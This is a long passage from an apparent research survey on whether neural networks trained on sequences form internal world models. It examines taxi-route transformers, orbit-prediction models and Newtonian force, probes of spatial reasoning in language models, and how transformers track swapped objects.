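The same analysis changes how to interpret the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the shared corner could be read correctly from the activations after both routes. The researchers then kept the routes fixed and moved the destination. The score was 0.98 for destinations at most 4 blocks away and 0.17 for those more than 60 blocks away. So the random-walk model does recognise that two routes have reached the same corner, contrary to what the score had seemed to show. It goes wrong somewhere along the continuations, and longer ones give it more opportunities to do so.

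If a weak position signal were the whole problem, strengthening it should cure the model. Beckmann and colleagues added the true corner's direction after every turn:

| Test | Original | With position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Long routes with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Applying a constant adjustment at one layer removed about two-thirds of the illegal routes but only about a quarter of the detour failures. This is a crude fix, so the remaining failures may have the same cause as the ones it removed. They may also have other, unidentified causes.

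### What remains of the original verdict

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the other two models, and there the original verdict largely survives:

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Corners for which the position edit usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
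| Next corner predicted correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Corners with all legal turns correctly encoded | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

These two models represent direction but, by these measures, have a poor map of Manhattan. Averaging activations may understate what the models represent. In the shortest-path model, a trained probe identified the position correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averages. But pushing the activation along the probe's directions produced the expected turn in only about 20% of cases, so most of what the probe reads seems to have little influence on the route.

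The claim that the random-walk model lacks a coherent map no longer seems tenable. But the model is still unreliable on unfamiliar routes, which matters to Marcus's argument because he requires a world model to be usable, not merely present. Its directions would also still include streets that don't exist, which makes them a poor basis for mapping a city.

The three models learned by the same method, so the difference must lie mainly in the routes. Model size and the amount of training don't explain it, since the noisy-path model is the same size as the random-walk model and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, because it went through its data five times. Random walks take every street out of a corner, including ones that no driver with a destination would choose, while efficient routes keep to a few. The Othello results left open whether the number of games or their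 purposefulness mattered, since the championship network had far fewer games as well as more purposeful ones. Ordinary text is purposeful too, which may be a reason not to expect it to produce maps as good as the random-walk model's, though nobody has tested that comparison directly.

The map also takes time to form. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk model through 300,000 training updates. After 3,000 updates, they could read the full set of legal turns for 98% of corners but could reliably identify only 22% of the corners. After 30,000, they could reliably identify 95%. The network apparently first grouped corners by their legal turns, which is nearly all that predicting a legal turn requires, and separated the individual corners later.

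### Predicting more than the next turn

A model might form a better map if it were trained to predict further ahead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this on the shortest-path routes in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. They trained models to predict the next four or eight tokens at once, then had them generate routes one turn at a time as usual.

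Their theory predicts a benefit and a cost. If two histories lead to the same future, predicting that future pulls their activations together, which should help compression. But it can also encourage shortcuts. In a tiny example, one training path runs from A through C to E and another from B through D to E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D, which appears in neither path, because D leads to E just as C does. To discourage this, Zhong and colleagues added a version that also trains each long-range prediction to match the activation the network computes once it has read the intervening turns. The results for Manhattan were:

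| Training target | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Success with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.692 |
| Next eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.716 |
| Next eight, matched to later activations | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 0.733 |

Predicting eight tokens changed compression by less than the sampling error and made the model worse at telling corners apart. Matching the activations improved compression slightly but did not restore distinction precision. At a detour rate of 1%, about two-thirds of routes contain no detour, so even the best of these models failed on most of the routes that did.

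Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, attribute the difficulty to attention. A transformer can look up any earlier token, so it doesn't have to compress the past into a single state. They add a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer activation from the current one and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, the activation must contain all the information in earlier tokens that helps predict later ones.

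Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-walk models, one trained with the extra target and one without. With the extra target, the probe identified the next corner in 95% of cases instead of 82%, and the activations pointed to the wrong corner on 0.24% of turns instead of 0.56%. Behaviour improved only slightly, as detour success rose from 77.5% to 78.5% and compression from 0.52 to 0.56. The random-walk models formed their maps with or without the extra target, and the choice of routes made by far the largest difference of everything the researchers varied.

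## A model trained on planetary orbits and whether it learns gravity

The taxi model needed only a fixed map of the streets and the taxi's current position. A planet's next position depends on its current position, its velocity and the pull of its sun, and a law of motion relates these. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict orbits, tested whether it had learned that law, and concluded that it had not. Later work disputes both the test and the reason for the failure.

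### Orbits as tokens

Each training sequence describes one simulated solar system, with a sun and up to ten planets. It lists the x and y coordinates of every body at regular intervals of either a week or six months, and the first token gives the interval. The simulation leaves out the pull of planets on one another, which is tiny compared with the sun's.

To turn coordinates into tokens, the researchers divided the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Each bin is about 2.1 million kilometres wide, between five and six times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. As in Othello-GPT, each token starts as a random vector, which contains no information about which bins are neighbours.

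The model had 109 million weights and trained on 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. By the paper's figures, repeating a planet's last position would already explain 99.8% of the variation around each orbit's average. But the model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, and still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

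### Kepler's ellipse and Newton's pull

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Anyone who knows a planet's ellipse, and how its speed varies along it, can predict where it will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between any two masses:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here r is the distance between the masses and G is a constant. To predict a planet's next position from the force, one needs only its last two positions. For a short time step Δt,

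$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} + \mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where **a** is the acceleration, which points at the sun and has size GM/r², with M the sun's mass. Take units in which GM is 1, a time step of 0.2, and a sun at (0, 0). A planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without the sun, it would carry straight on to (1.020, 0.199). At a distance of 1 the acceleration is 1, which moves the planet 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199). At a distance of 2 the acceleration would be a quarter as large and would move it only 0.01.

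A follower of Kepler would note that this orbit is a circle of radius 1 and move the planet a little further round it, which also gives (0.980, 0.199). We therefore can't tell from good predictions which method a network uses. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that Kepler's and Newton's models worked about equally well on orbits, but that Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks. Newton's formulas also cover cannonballs and tides, which is the kind of reuse Marcus asks for.

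### Retraining as a probe

Vafa and colleagues' test relies on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when many fit the same few examples. They reasoned that a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise from a few examples according to the state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities in Newton's equations.

The simplest case is a frog that moves along a row of lily pads, calling out "left", "right" or "stay" at each step, where the hidden state is the pad it is on. The researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and retrain the model on 100 sequences of calls with the matching labels. They repeat this with 100 random labellings. The retrained model should always give the same label to sequences that end on the same pad, and should often give different labels to sequences that end on different pads. With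 five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 for the first property and 0.68 for the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

For planets the procedure is similar:

1. Pick a random linear rule that turns the six numbers of the state into one number.
2. Label one point in each of 100 orbits with the rule's output, and retrain a copy of the model on those points.
3. Have that copy predict the output for other orbits.
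4. Repeat with 100 rules, then measure how far apart the copies' predictions are for each pair of inputs.

If m with subscript k is the copy retrained on rule k, the average squared difference is

$$d(x_i,x_j)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\big(m_k(x_i)-m_k(x_j)\big)^2$$

A small d means that the model treats the two inputs as alike. The researchers compared these differences with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The transformer's differences matched the oracle's poorly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

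The Othello results give some reason for caution about this method. A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training had not helped. Yet after retraining to identify which colour had more discs, the Othello model was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Interventions had also shown that such a network uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

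Random labels may be the problem, because a network that represents each square separately gains little from doing so when the label depends arbitrarily on the whole board. Vafa and colleagues do find that, across five architectures, models with better scores tend to do better on new board tasks, but the correlation ranges from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task. This objection applies less to the test with planets, because its rules are simple functions of the state.

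### Asking for forces

The researchers then retrained the orbit model to predict gravitational force. They gave it the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the other points. Next, they retrained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and looked for a formula that described its predictions.

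They used symbolic regression, a program that searches through combinations of basic operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the model's predictions, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
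| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Their outputs vary by less than a factor of two, because the cosine of a sine or cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1. The planets' masses alone should make the true force vary ten-thousandfold.

Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when nothing simple fits, so the table probably shows that the predictions were disorderly and doesn't imply that the network contains five strange laws. The comparison with an oracle is stronger evidence. For each new point, the oracle averaged the forces at the two most similar states in the training data, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

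Vafa and colleagues also tested three chatbots from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the size of the force given for ten of them. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor, although such models are trained on a great deal of physics. Because the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, the chatbots may have failed to recognise them as forces rather than to apply the law of gravity.

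### Is the test fair?

The model had to predict the force on each planet, which depends on the planet's mass, but an orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. The gravitational force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but so is the force needed to accelerate it. The mass therefore cancels out, and a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path around the same sun. A planet's mass also affects how much its sun moves, but the suns barely move in the main simulation.

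The researchers partly allowed for this. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1. In the larger test, they gave the model two true forces from every test orbit. They also trained another model on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. That model failed too, so missing information can't fully explain the failures. Symbolic regression gave m₁/exp(r) for its forces, a formula in which force correctly falls with distance, but at the wrong rate and without depending on one of the masses. The comparison still favours the oracle, though, because it received the masses directly and the transformer had to work them out.

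Retraining can also damage the representations it is meant to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and fitted linear probes to the model's activations without changing its weights. They report that the probes recovered the inverse-square relation with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after retraining. By their account, retraining lowered the error by discarding quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, in favour of constants such as mass.

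If so, the formulas that Vafa and colleagues found describe a network that retraining had already damaged. That doesn't mean the original network computed forces, since any record of a planet's distance from its sun will correlate with 1/r².

Looking for forces in a model trained only to predict positions may also seem unreasonable. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu points out that people can predict the path of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and that different world models can fit the same observations. Vafa told MIT that his team was asking whether models have made the leap to a world model so far, not whether they can. That is a fair question to ask of next-word training. But a model that fails to learn Newton's law could still have some other lasting representation of space and time.

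### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure and ways to fix it, starting with the tokens. The released orbit model assigns a vector to each of its 7,000 bins, and a linear probe on those vectors recovered the bins' positions with an R² of only 0.86. If the bins are evenly spaced, the typical error is about 11 astronomical units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

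They argue that a network can't compute an inverse-square force without a good map of distances. This can't be quite right, because the same network predicts positions very precisely. Its later layers presumably use finer information than a linear probe finds in the initial vectors. The poor map in those vectors may still make a simple law of distance harder to learn.

In small experiments with points moving back and forth along a line, the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

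$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\; D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the gains from more data slowed as the dataset grew.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers for the coordinates, so that nearby places have similar inputs from the start. This is no longer strictly next-word training. Vafa and colleagues had tried it and found that tokens worked better, apparently because small errors build up when the network reads its own predictions, and the predicted planets fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions, which trained the network to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, predicting numbers worked better than predicting tokens at every dataset size they tried.

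The network still didn't favour forces until they also limited how far back it could look. They fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse:

| Positions the network can read | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network shifted steadily from one description to the other between these two settings. Liu and colleagues call the network Keplerian when its input is a long stretch of past positions and Newtonian when its input is a short one. The longer input gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less affected by noise than a force computed from two. Training that rewards only accurate positions thus does not push a network toward computing forces when its input covers the whole orbit.

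These figures also matter for interpreting the probes that Internò and colleagues used. An R² of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, so even a network that mainly fits ellipses can pass a correlation threshold of 0.90 for forces. The datasets differ, but a correlation at that level can't establish that a network is Newtonian.

Even 0.999 is less conclusive than it seems. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

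$$\mathbf a_t \approx \frac{\mathbf r_{t+1}-2\mathbf r_t+\mathbf r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

If a network's activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe can obtain the acceleration by adding and subtracting them, even if the network never computed a force. Every sun in this dataset also has the same mass, so the probe didn't have to account for differences in mass. Liu and colleagues didn't intervene on the force to see whether the predicted path would bend accordingly, which would be the natural next experiment.

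### How much has to be built in?

The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that general assumptions about smoothness, stability and locality in time are enough to produce the right world model, which is "impossible to learn" without them. Marcus and Davis might welcome this conclusion.

The experiments don't fully support the second half of that claim. The map of positions formed from random tokens when there were few enough bins or enough data, so a network can learn spatial smoothness. The evidence that locality in time is required is stronger, at least when orbits are the only training data. But restricting the model this way made its predictions worse, and Liu himself advises against doing so strictly. He prefers that some attention heads work locally while others attend to the whole history.

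The researchers also built in far less than an innate grasp of space, time and causality. They gave the network the information that nearby positions are similar and that only the recent past matters, but nothing about objects or attraction. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) is closer to what Marcus and Davis had in mind. It trained a network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, planets and large moons, and symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But as Vafa and colleagues note, the design of that network already included Newton's laws of motion, so it had to find only the force and the masses.

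Liu suggests more varied training as an alternative. A model can predict an orbit by fitting an ellipse because a planet keeps retracing the same path, but this method would fail on chaotic motion, where forces still apply. Liu's suggestion agrees with the taxi experiment, in which the choice of routes mattered more than changes to the training target.

A recent study of video offers some support. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, further trained six video generators on videos of lamps hanging from ceilings that shook as in recorded earthquakes. The lamps' movements have no fixed shape for a model to continue, and the training objective did not refer to physics. A real pendulum's swing takes 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10, and five of the six models reproduced this effect. Only one did so reliably from a single picture, in three of four attempts,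 while the others needed two seconds of earlier motion. The models had already been trained on other video, so the result is little evidence of what models can learn from text. The researchers count a law as learned if the motion obeys it, whatever form it takes inside the model, so a model that had learned the pendulum's equivalent of Kepler's ellipse would also pass.

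## Following positions described in a text

When a model reads a new story, it has to work out from the text where things are, such as where a character left her keys. Its weights don't contain this layout, and the next sentence may change it. Othello-GPT and the taxi model also tracked changing positions, but always on the same board or the same streets.

### Early evidence from beakers and rooms

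*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) gave the first evidence that models of ordinary text can follow positions described in a text. They fitted probes to the internal representations of two transformers, BART and T5, as the models processed texts about changing situations. Some texts came from Alchemy, a dataset about beakers whose contents change, and the probe had to predict what each beaker held. Others came from TextWorld, which generates text adventure games. The games all had the same rooms, but the objects started in different places.

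The probes recovered the states of individual objects from both BART and T5. The researchers had trained the models further on these texts, but they attribute most of the success to the earlier training on ordinary text. However, both models learned by restoring missing or damaged text rather than by predicting the next word. The result therefore shows what a model can learn from text, but is weaker evidence about next-word training.

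*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) raises the usual objection that a model may not use what a probe can extract. It also reports that adding descriptions of the beakers' states to the training text made a model better at predicting both the states and the ordinary text. A model trained on the ordinary text alone had evidently kept an incomplete record of the beakers, although a better record would have helped it predict words.

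### Three spatial tasks without written reasoning

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on three kinds of spatial question. Each question had four options, and the model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not write out its reasoning. The accuracies below are for 200 English questions of each kind, and guessing would give 25%.

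| Task | Example | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | Llama-3-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | B is left of A, C behind B, D behind C and E right of D. Where is E relative to A? (Behind) | 50% | 49% | 4% |
| Orientation | Face north, then turn right, left, around and right. Which way are you facing? (West) | 23% | 28% | 2% |
| Movement | From (0, 0, 0), go forward 3 and right 2, reflect across the z-axis, then go up 1. Where are you? | 55.5% | 62% | 2% |

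Llama's scores are probably weak evidence about how it handles space. It scored far below chance, so it must usually have produced something other than a usable letter. Qwen did clearly better than chance on relations and movement but not on orientation.

Some of the movement questions may also be faulty. Taken literally, reflecting a point across the z-axis reverses the signs of its x and y coordinates, so the example should end at (−2, −3, 1), which isn't one of the four options. The intended answer seems to be (2, 3, 1), which comes from reversing the sign of the z coordinate while it is still zero.

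An and colleagues then fitted linear probes for the quantity that each question asks about. These are the best R² values in English, with the layer where each occurred:

| Model | Relations | Orientation | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.31 (layer 31) | about 0 | 0.17 (layer 31) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 0.37 (layer 19) | about 0 | 0.40 (layer 20) |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 0.38 (layer 25) | about 0 | 0.39 (layer 26) |

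With an R² of 0.4, the typical error is 77% of the spread in positions, about as bad as in the Llama-2 probe's map of New York. The probes recovered positions as well from Llama, which answered almost nothing correctly, as from the tuned Qwen. They did worse on the base Qwen, although it matched the tuned version on questions about relations and nearly matched it on movement. So across these models, a model's probe score poorly predicts how well it answers.

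The scores could be too low or too high. Each probe fit more than 3,500 weights per coordinate to only 2,000 examples, so more data might have raised the scores. But An and colleagues don't compare their results with a simple baseline. Adding up every "right 2" and "left 3" in the text would predict part of the final position without a network.

The paper's exact figures may also be unreliable. For movement, the text gives a peak R² of about 0.25 at layer 16, while the table gives 0.40 at layer 20. The table also puts the base Qwen's best results at layer 31, but Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers. Across all the models and languages, however, the probes could partly read positions but could not read headings.

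### Does the position fade?

To test whether the network uses these positions, An and colleagues changed one instruction in a movement question, such as "left" to "right". They then copied activations from the network's run on the changed question into its run on the original, a method called activation patching. This moved the answer towards the changed route's endpoint, most strongly in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the last layers. Since the probes also did worse in the last layers, An and colleagues call the representations "transient" and "weakly integrated into final predictions".

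"Transient" could mean that the position fades from layer to layer while the network processes one token, or that it is lost as the model processes later tokens. An and colleagues measured fading across layers. Their models produced a single token and stopped, so the experiment can't show whether the position would still have been available a sentence later.

Some fading across layers is expected, because the last layers have to produce a letter, and once the network has chosen C, it no longer needs the coordinates. This loss needn't affect later tokens, because their middle layers read from the middle layers of earlier tokens, not the last ones. In the taxi model, erasing the positions stored at earlier tokens made the current position almost unreadable, which shows that a network can rely on stored positions over many tokens.

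The weak effect of patching in the last layers is also ambiguous. A transformer computes the next token only from the last token's activation after the last layer, so replacing that whole activation would have made the model give the other question's answer every time. The researchers must therefore have patched earlier tokens or only part of the activation. If they patched earlier tokens, the effect should disappear in late layers even in a model that tracks positions perfectly, because attention has already copied the needed information to the last token by then.

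To test for loss over time, researchers could add several unrelated sentences after the movements, then one more movement, and probe again. They would also have to intervene on the activations at the earlier tokens to see whether the new position depends on those activations.

An and colleagues also claim that different spatial tasks use mostly different features. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many small features, and found an overlap of only 12% to 18% between tasks. This would count against a general scheme of space that persists across tasks. But they trained separate autoencoders for each task, on the layer where that task's probe did best, so the features could differ even if the network reused the same information.

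They also removed the most important spatial features, which lowered accuracy by 14.5% on movement and 29% on orientation. The orientation figure is hard to interpret. The tuned Qwen was right only 28% of the time on orientation, so the 29% must be a relative drop, to about 20%. That is below chance, but removing information that the model wasn't using successfully should have left it at chance.

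### Household scenes in eight languages

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes MentalMap, a test in eight languages about virtual houses. Its tasks progress from simple facts about objects, through questions about viewpoint and about events that change the scene, to a full description of the scene as a graph. Pan and colleagues tested thirteen models and looked only at their answers, not at their activations.

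Questions about viewpoint were by far the hardest. They require a model to convert between directions in the room and directions relative to an observer, or to work out what changes when the observer turns. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 89% of the simplest questions correctly but only about a quarter of those about viewpoint. No model that did reasonably well on simple facts scored even half as high on viewpoint in any language. Together with Qwen's guessing on orientation, this suggests that current models have more trouble with which way something faces than with where it is.

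Models did better on questions about a changing scene. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 57% of them right in English, and Google's Gemma-3-27B got 71%. But a correct answer doesn't always mean that a model followed the events. Falcon3-10B got 54% of these questions right, yet only 5.6% of the events it reported matched the actual ones.

Pan and colleagues also gave the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who couldn't take notes. The speakers scored 0% on viewpoint questions in all eight languages and averaged 41% on questions about changing scenes. The researchers conclude that people and models both struggle to hold a scene in memory when it is described only in words. The sample was small, and skipped questions counted as wrong. Skipping may partly explain the zeros, since some viewpoint questions have yes-or-no answers, which people would sometimes guess correctly. Still,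 the comparison adds to Scott Alexander's case that such mistakes don't show that a system has no model of the world.

### Turns and steps are easy in theory

A transformer doesn't need many layers to work out which way someone is facing. Number the directions clockwise, with north as 0, east as 1, south as 2 and west as 3. A right turn adds 1, turning around adds 2 and a left turn adds 3. After t turns, the heading is

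$$h_t = \Big(h_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} a_i\Big) \bmod 4$$

where a is the number for each turn and "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. The question in the orientation row of the table starts at 0 and adds 1, 3, 2 and 1. The total is 7, the remainder is 3, and the answer is west.

The order of the turns makes no difference to the sum, so the network needn't process them one by one. Attention can combine all the earlier turns at once, and the feed-forward block can then find the remainder. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that a single layer can do this for a sequence of any given length. Once each token has its heading, a later layer can add up the displacements:

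$$p_t = p_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i\,u(h_i)$$

Here d is the number of steps forward and u is the unit vector for the heading. A walk of five moves, starting at (0, 0) and facing north, works out as follows:

| Move | Turn | Heading | Displacement | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward 3 | 0 | North | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Right, forward 2 | 1 | East | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Right, forward 1 | 1 | South | (0, −1) | (2, 2) |
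| Around, forward 4 | 2 | North | (0, 4) | (2, 6) |
| Left, forward 2 | 3 | West | (−2, 0) | (0, 6) |

A walk of five hundred moves would need no more layers than a shorter one. Walls make the position harder to compute, because a step into a wall has no effect, but Liu, Ash and colleagues also prove that two layers are enough to follow someone along a corridor with a wall at each end. Qwen2.5-7B has more than enough layers for either task, so its guessing on orientation must come from what it learned, not from a limit of its architecture.

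### Swaps are harder

The sums work because earlier moves don't change what a later turn or step does. Exchanges between people are different. Suppose that five people start in rooms 1 to 5 and then swap rooms:

| Swap | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1. Ann and Cat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2. Cat and Eve | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Ben and Dev | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
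| 4. Ann and Eve | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Ben and Cat | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If Cat and Eve had swapped before Ann and Cat did, Ann would be in room 5 instead of room 3 after the two swaps. Counting how often each pair swapped is therefore not enough to work out where everyone is.

A network can still combine swaps instead of going through the list one at a time. In the first round, it can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rule, under which Ann takes Cat's room, Cat takes Eve's and Eve takes Ann's. At the same time, it can combine swaps 3 and 4 into a rule under which Ben exchanges rooms with Dev, and Ann with Eve. In the second round, it can combine these two rules into a simpler one, under which Cat exchanges rooms with Eve, and Ben with Dev. Adding swap 5 in the third round gives the last row of the table. This takes three rounds instead of five steps, and each further round doubles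 the number of swaps the network can handle. Ten rounds are enough for about a thousand swaps, and twenty for about a million.

The number of rounds still grows with the text, while the number of layers is fixed. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain how this limits transformers. TC⁰ is the class of problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Given standard assumptions about the precision of its numbers, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰. For a second class, NC¹, the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking arbitrary reshufflings of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, no such transformer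 can track five objects through texts of unlimited length.

Tracking three or four objects as they are swapped is a problem in TC⁰, because it splits into simpler parts such as counters. For three objects, a network only needs to record whether the number of swaps is odd or even and keep a count that restarts after 3.

The limit concerns texts of unbounded length, so it can't explain why a model with dozens of layers loses track of a character after ten sentences. Whether the limit applies also depends on how the text describes the changes. Merrill and colleagues point out that a widely used test of object tracking avoids the hard version of the problem, which can be expressed in a text where Alice and Carl trade coins. Many stories name the new place. After "she went into the garden", a model can find her by looking up the last place she was said to go. Long chains of exchanges are rare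 in fiction but occur in computer code, where one line may swap the values of two variables.

### What trained networks do

Merrill and colleagues also trained small networks on three problems, each with 60 possible states, and recorded how many layers each network needed to reach 90% accuracy. The order of the moves made no difference in one problem, as with turns, but it mattered in the other two, where transformers needed more layers as the sequences became longer. This happened even with a problem that is in TC⁰, so training may fail to find a solution that needs only a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network, which overwrites one internal state at every step, solved all three problems with one layer at every length they tried.

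Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers such as Pythia-160M, a small base model, to track reshufflings of three or five objects, using up to a million sequences of 100 reshufflings. They found that the models combined neighbouring reshufflings in pairs, then combined the pairs, much as in the worked example. In support of this, a probe could read the arrangement for exponentially longer sequences from layer to layer, and interventions on the activations showed the same doubling. They found no evidence that any of the models went through the reshufflings one at a time.

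Some of the networks first computed whether the total reshuffling amounted to an odd or even number of swaps. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements, and the networks then used the pairing method to narrow down the rest. The order of the training examples alone sometimes determined which method a network learned. Both methods worked on sequences up to roughly the length of those used in training, but accuracy fell steeply on longer ones.

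A probe for current positions could find nothing in the middle layers of a network that works this way, even if the network tracks those positions correctly. These layers hold the combined effect of the last two, four or eight moves, but not yet anyone's position.

Training gave the networks the correct arrangement after every move, which a reader of prose doesn't get. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same method to follow situations described in ordinary language. Their experiment shows that a language model can learn an internal method for updating positions, but not that next-word training on prose produces one.

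### Writing the steps down

If a model writes out the table of rooms one row at a time, it no longer needs to combine the swaps in its layers. To produce the row for swap 4, it only has to look up the row for swap 3 and exchange two entries:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1},\, a_t)$$

where s is the arrangement and a is the latest swap. Each token it writes also gives the model another full pass through its layers. In the experiments by Liu, Ash and colleagues, the shortcuts that transformers learned often failed on sequences longer than those in training. Training them to write out intermediate states, with attention biased towards recent tokens, guided them to the step-by-step solution instead.

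The effect on a current model can be enormous. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave Qwen3.8-27B texts describing reshufflings of five objects. Without written reasoning, the model answered 3 of 100 correctly when there were only two reshufflings, usually by repeating the latest one as if it were the answer. With written reasoning, it did much better:

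| Reshufflings | Texts tested | Every arrangement correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 96 |
| 4 | 100 | 99 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 50 | 50 |
| 32 | 50 | 50 |
| 64 | 25 | 23 |
| 128 | 8 | 6 |
| 256 | 4 | 1 |

The limit on sequences of unlimited length can't explain why Qwen fails at two reshufflings, because Pythia-160M, a far smaller model, learned to combine a hundred when it was trained on exactly this task. Qwen has apparently not learned to do this for this kind of text, and relies on working in writing instead.

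Lee also tested ten models on documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents by reasoning in text, while four other models solved none. Sonnet wrote about 30 tokens of reasoning per swap whether there were 100, 300 or 1,000 swaps, as one would expect from a model that uses its text as a running record.

Some of the models that failed could read each swap correctly but had trouble combining the swaps. When Lee had seven models only list the swaps, 50 lines at a time, and used a program to apply them in order, this method solved every document for all seven. Lee works for a company and is the study's only author, so independent tests would be useful. The samples are also small, and these models have had much more than next-word training.

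Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee a useful record of positions. In Pan and colleagues' tests, a prompt to reason step by step raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on viewpoint questions from 10% to 43% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 percentage points. On questions about changing scenes, the prompt raised DeepSeek's score by 13 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 8.

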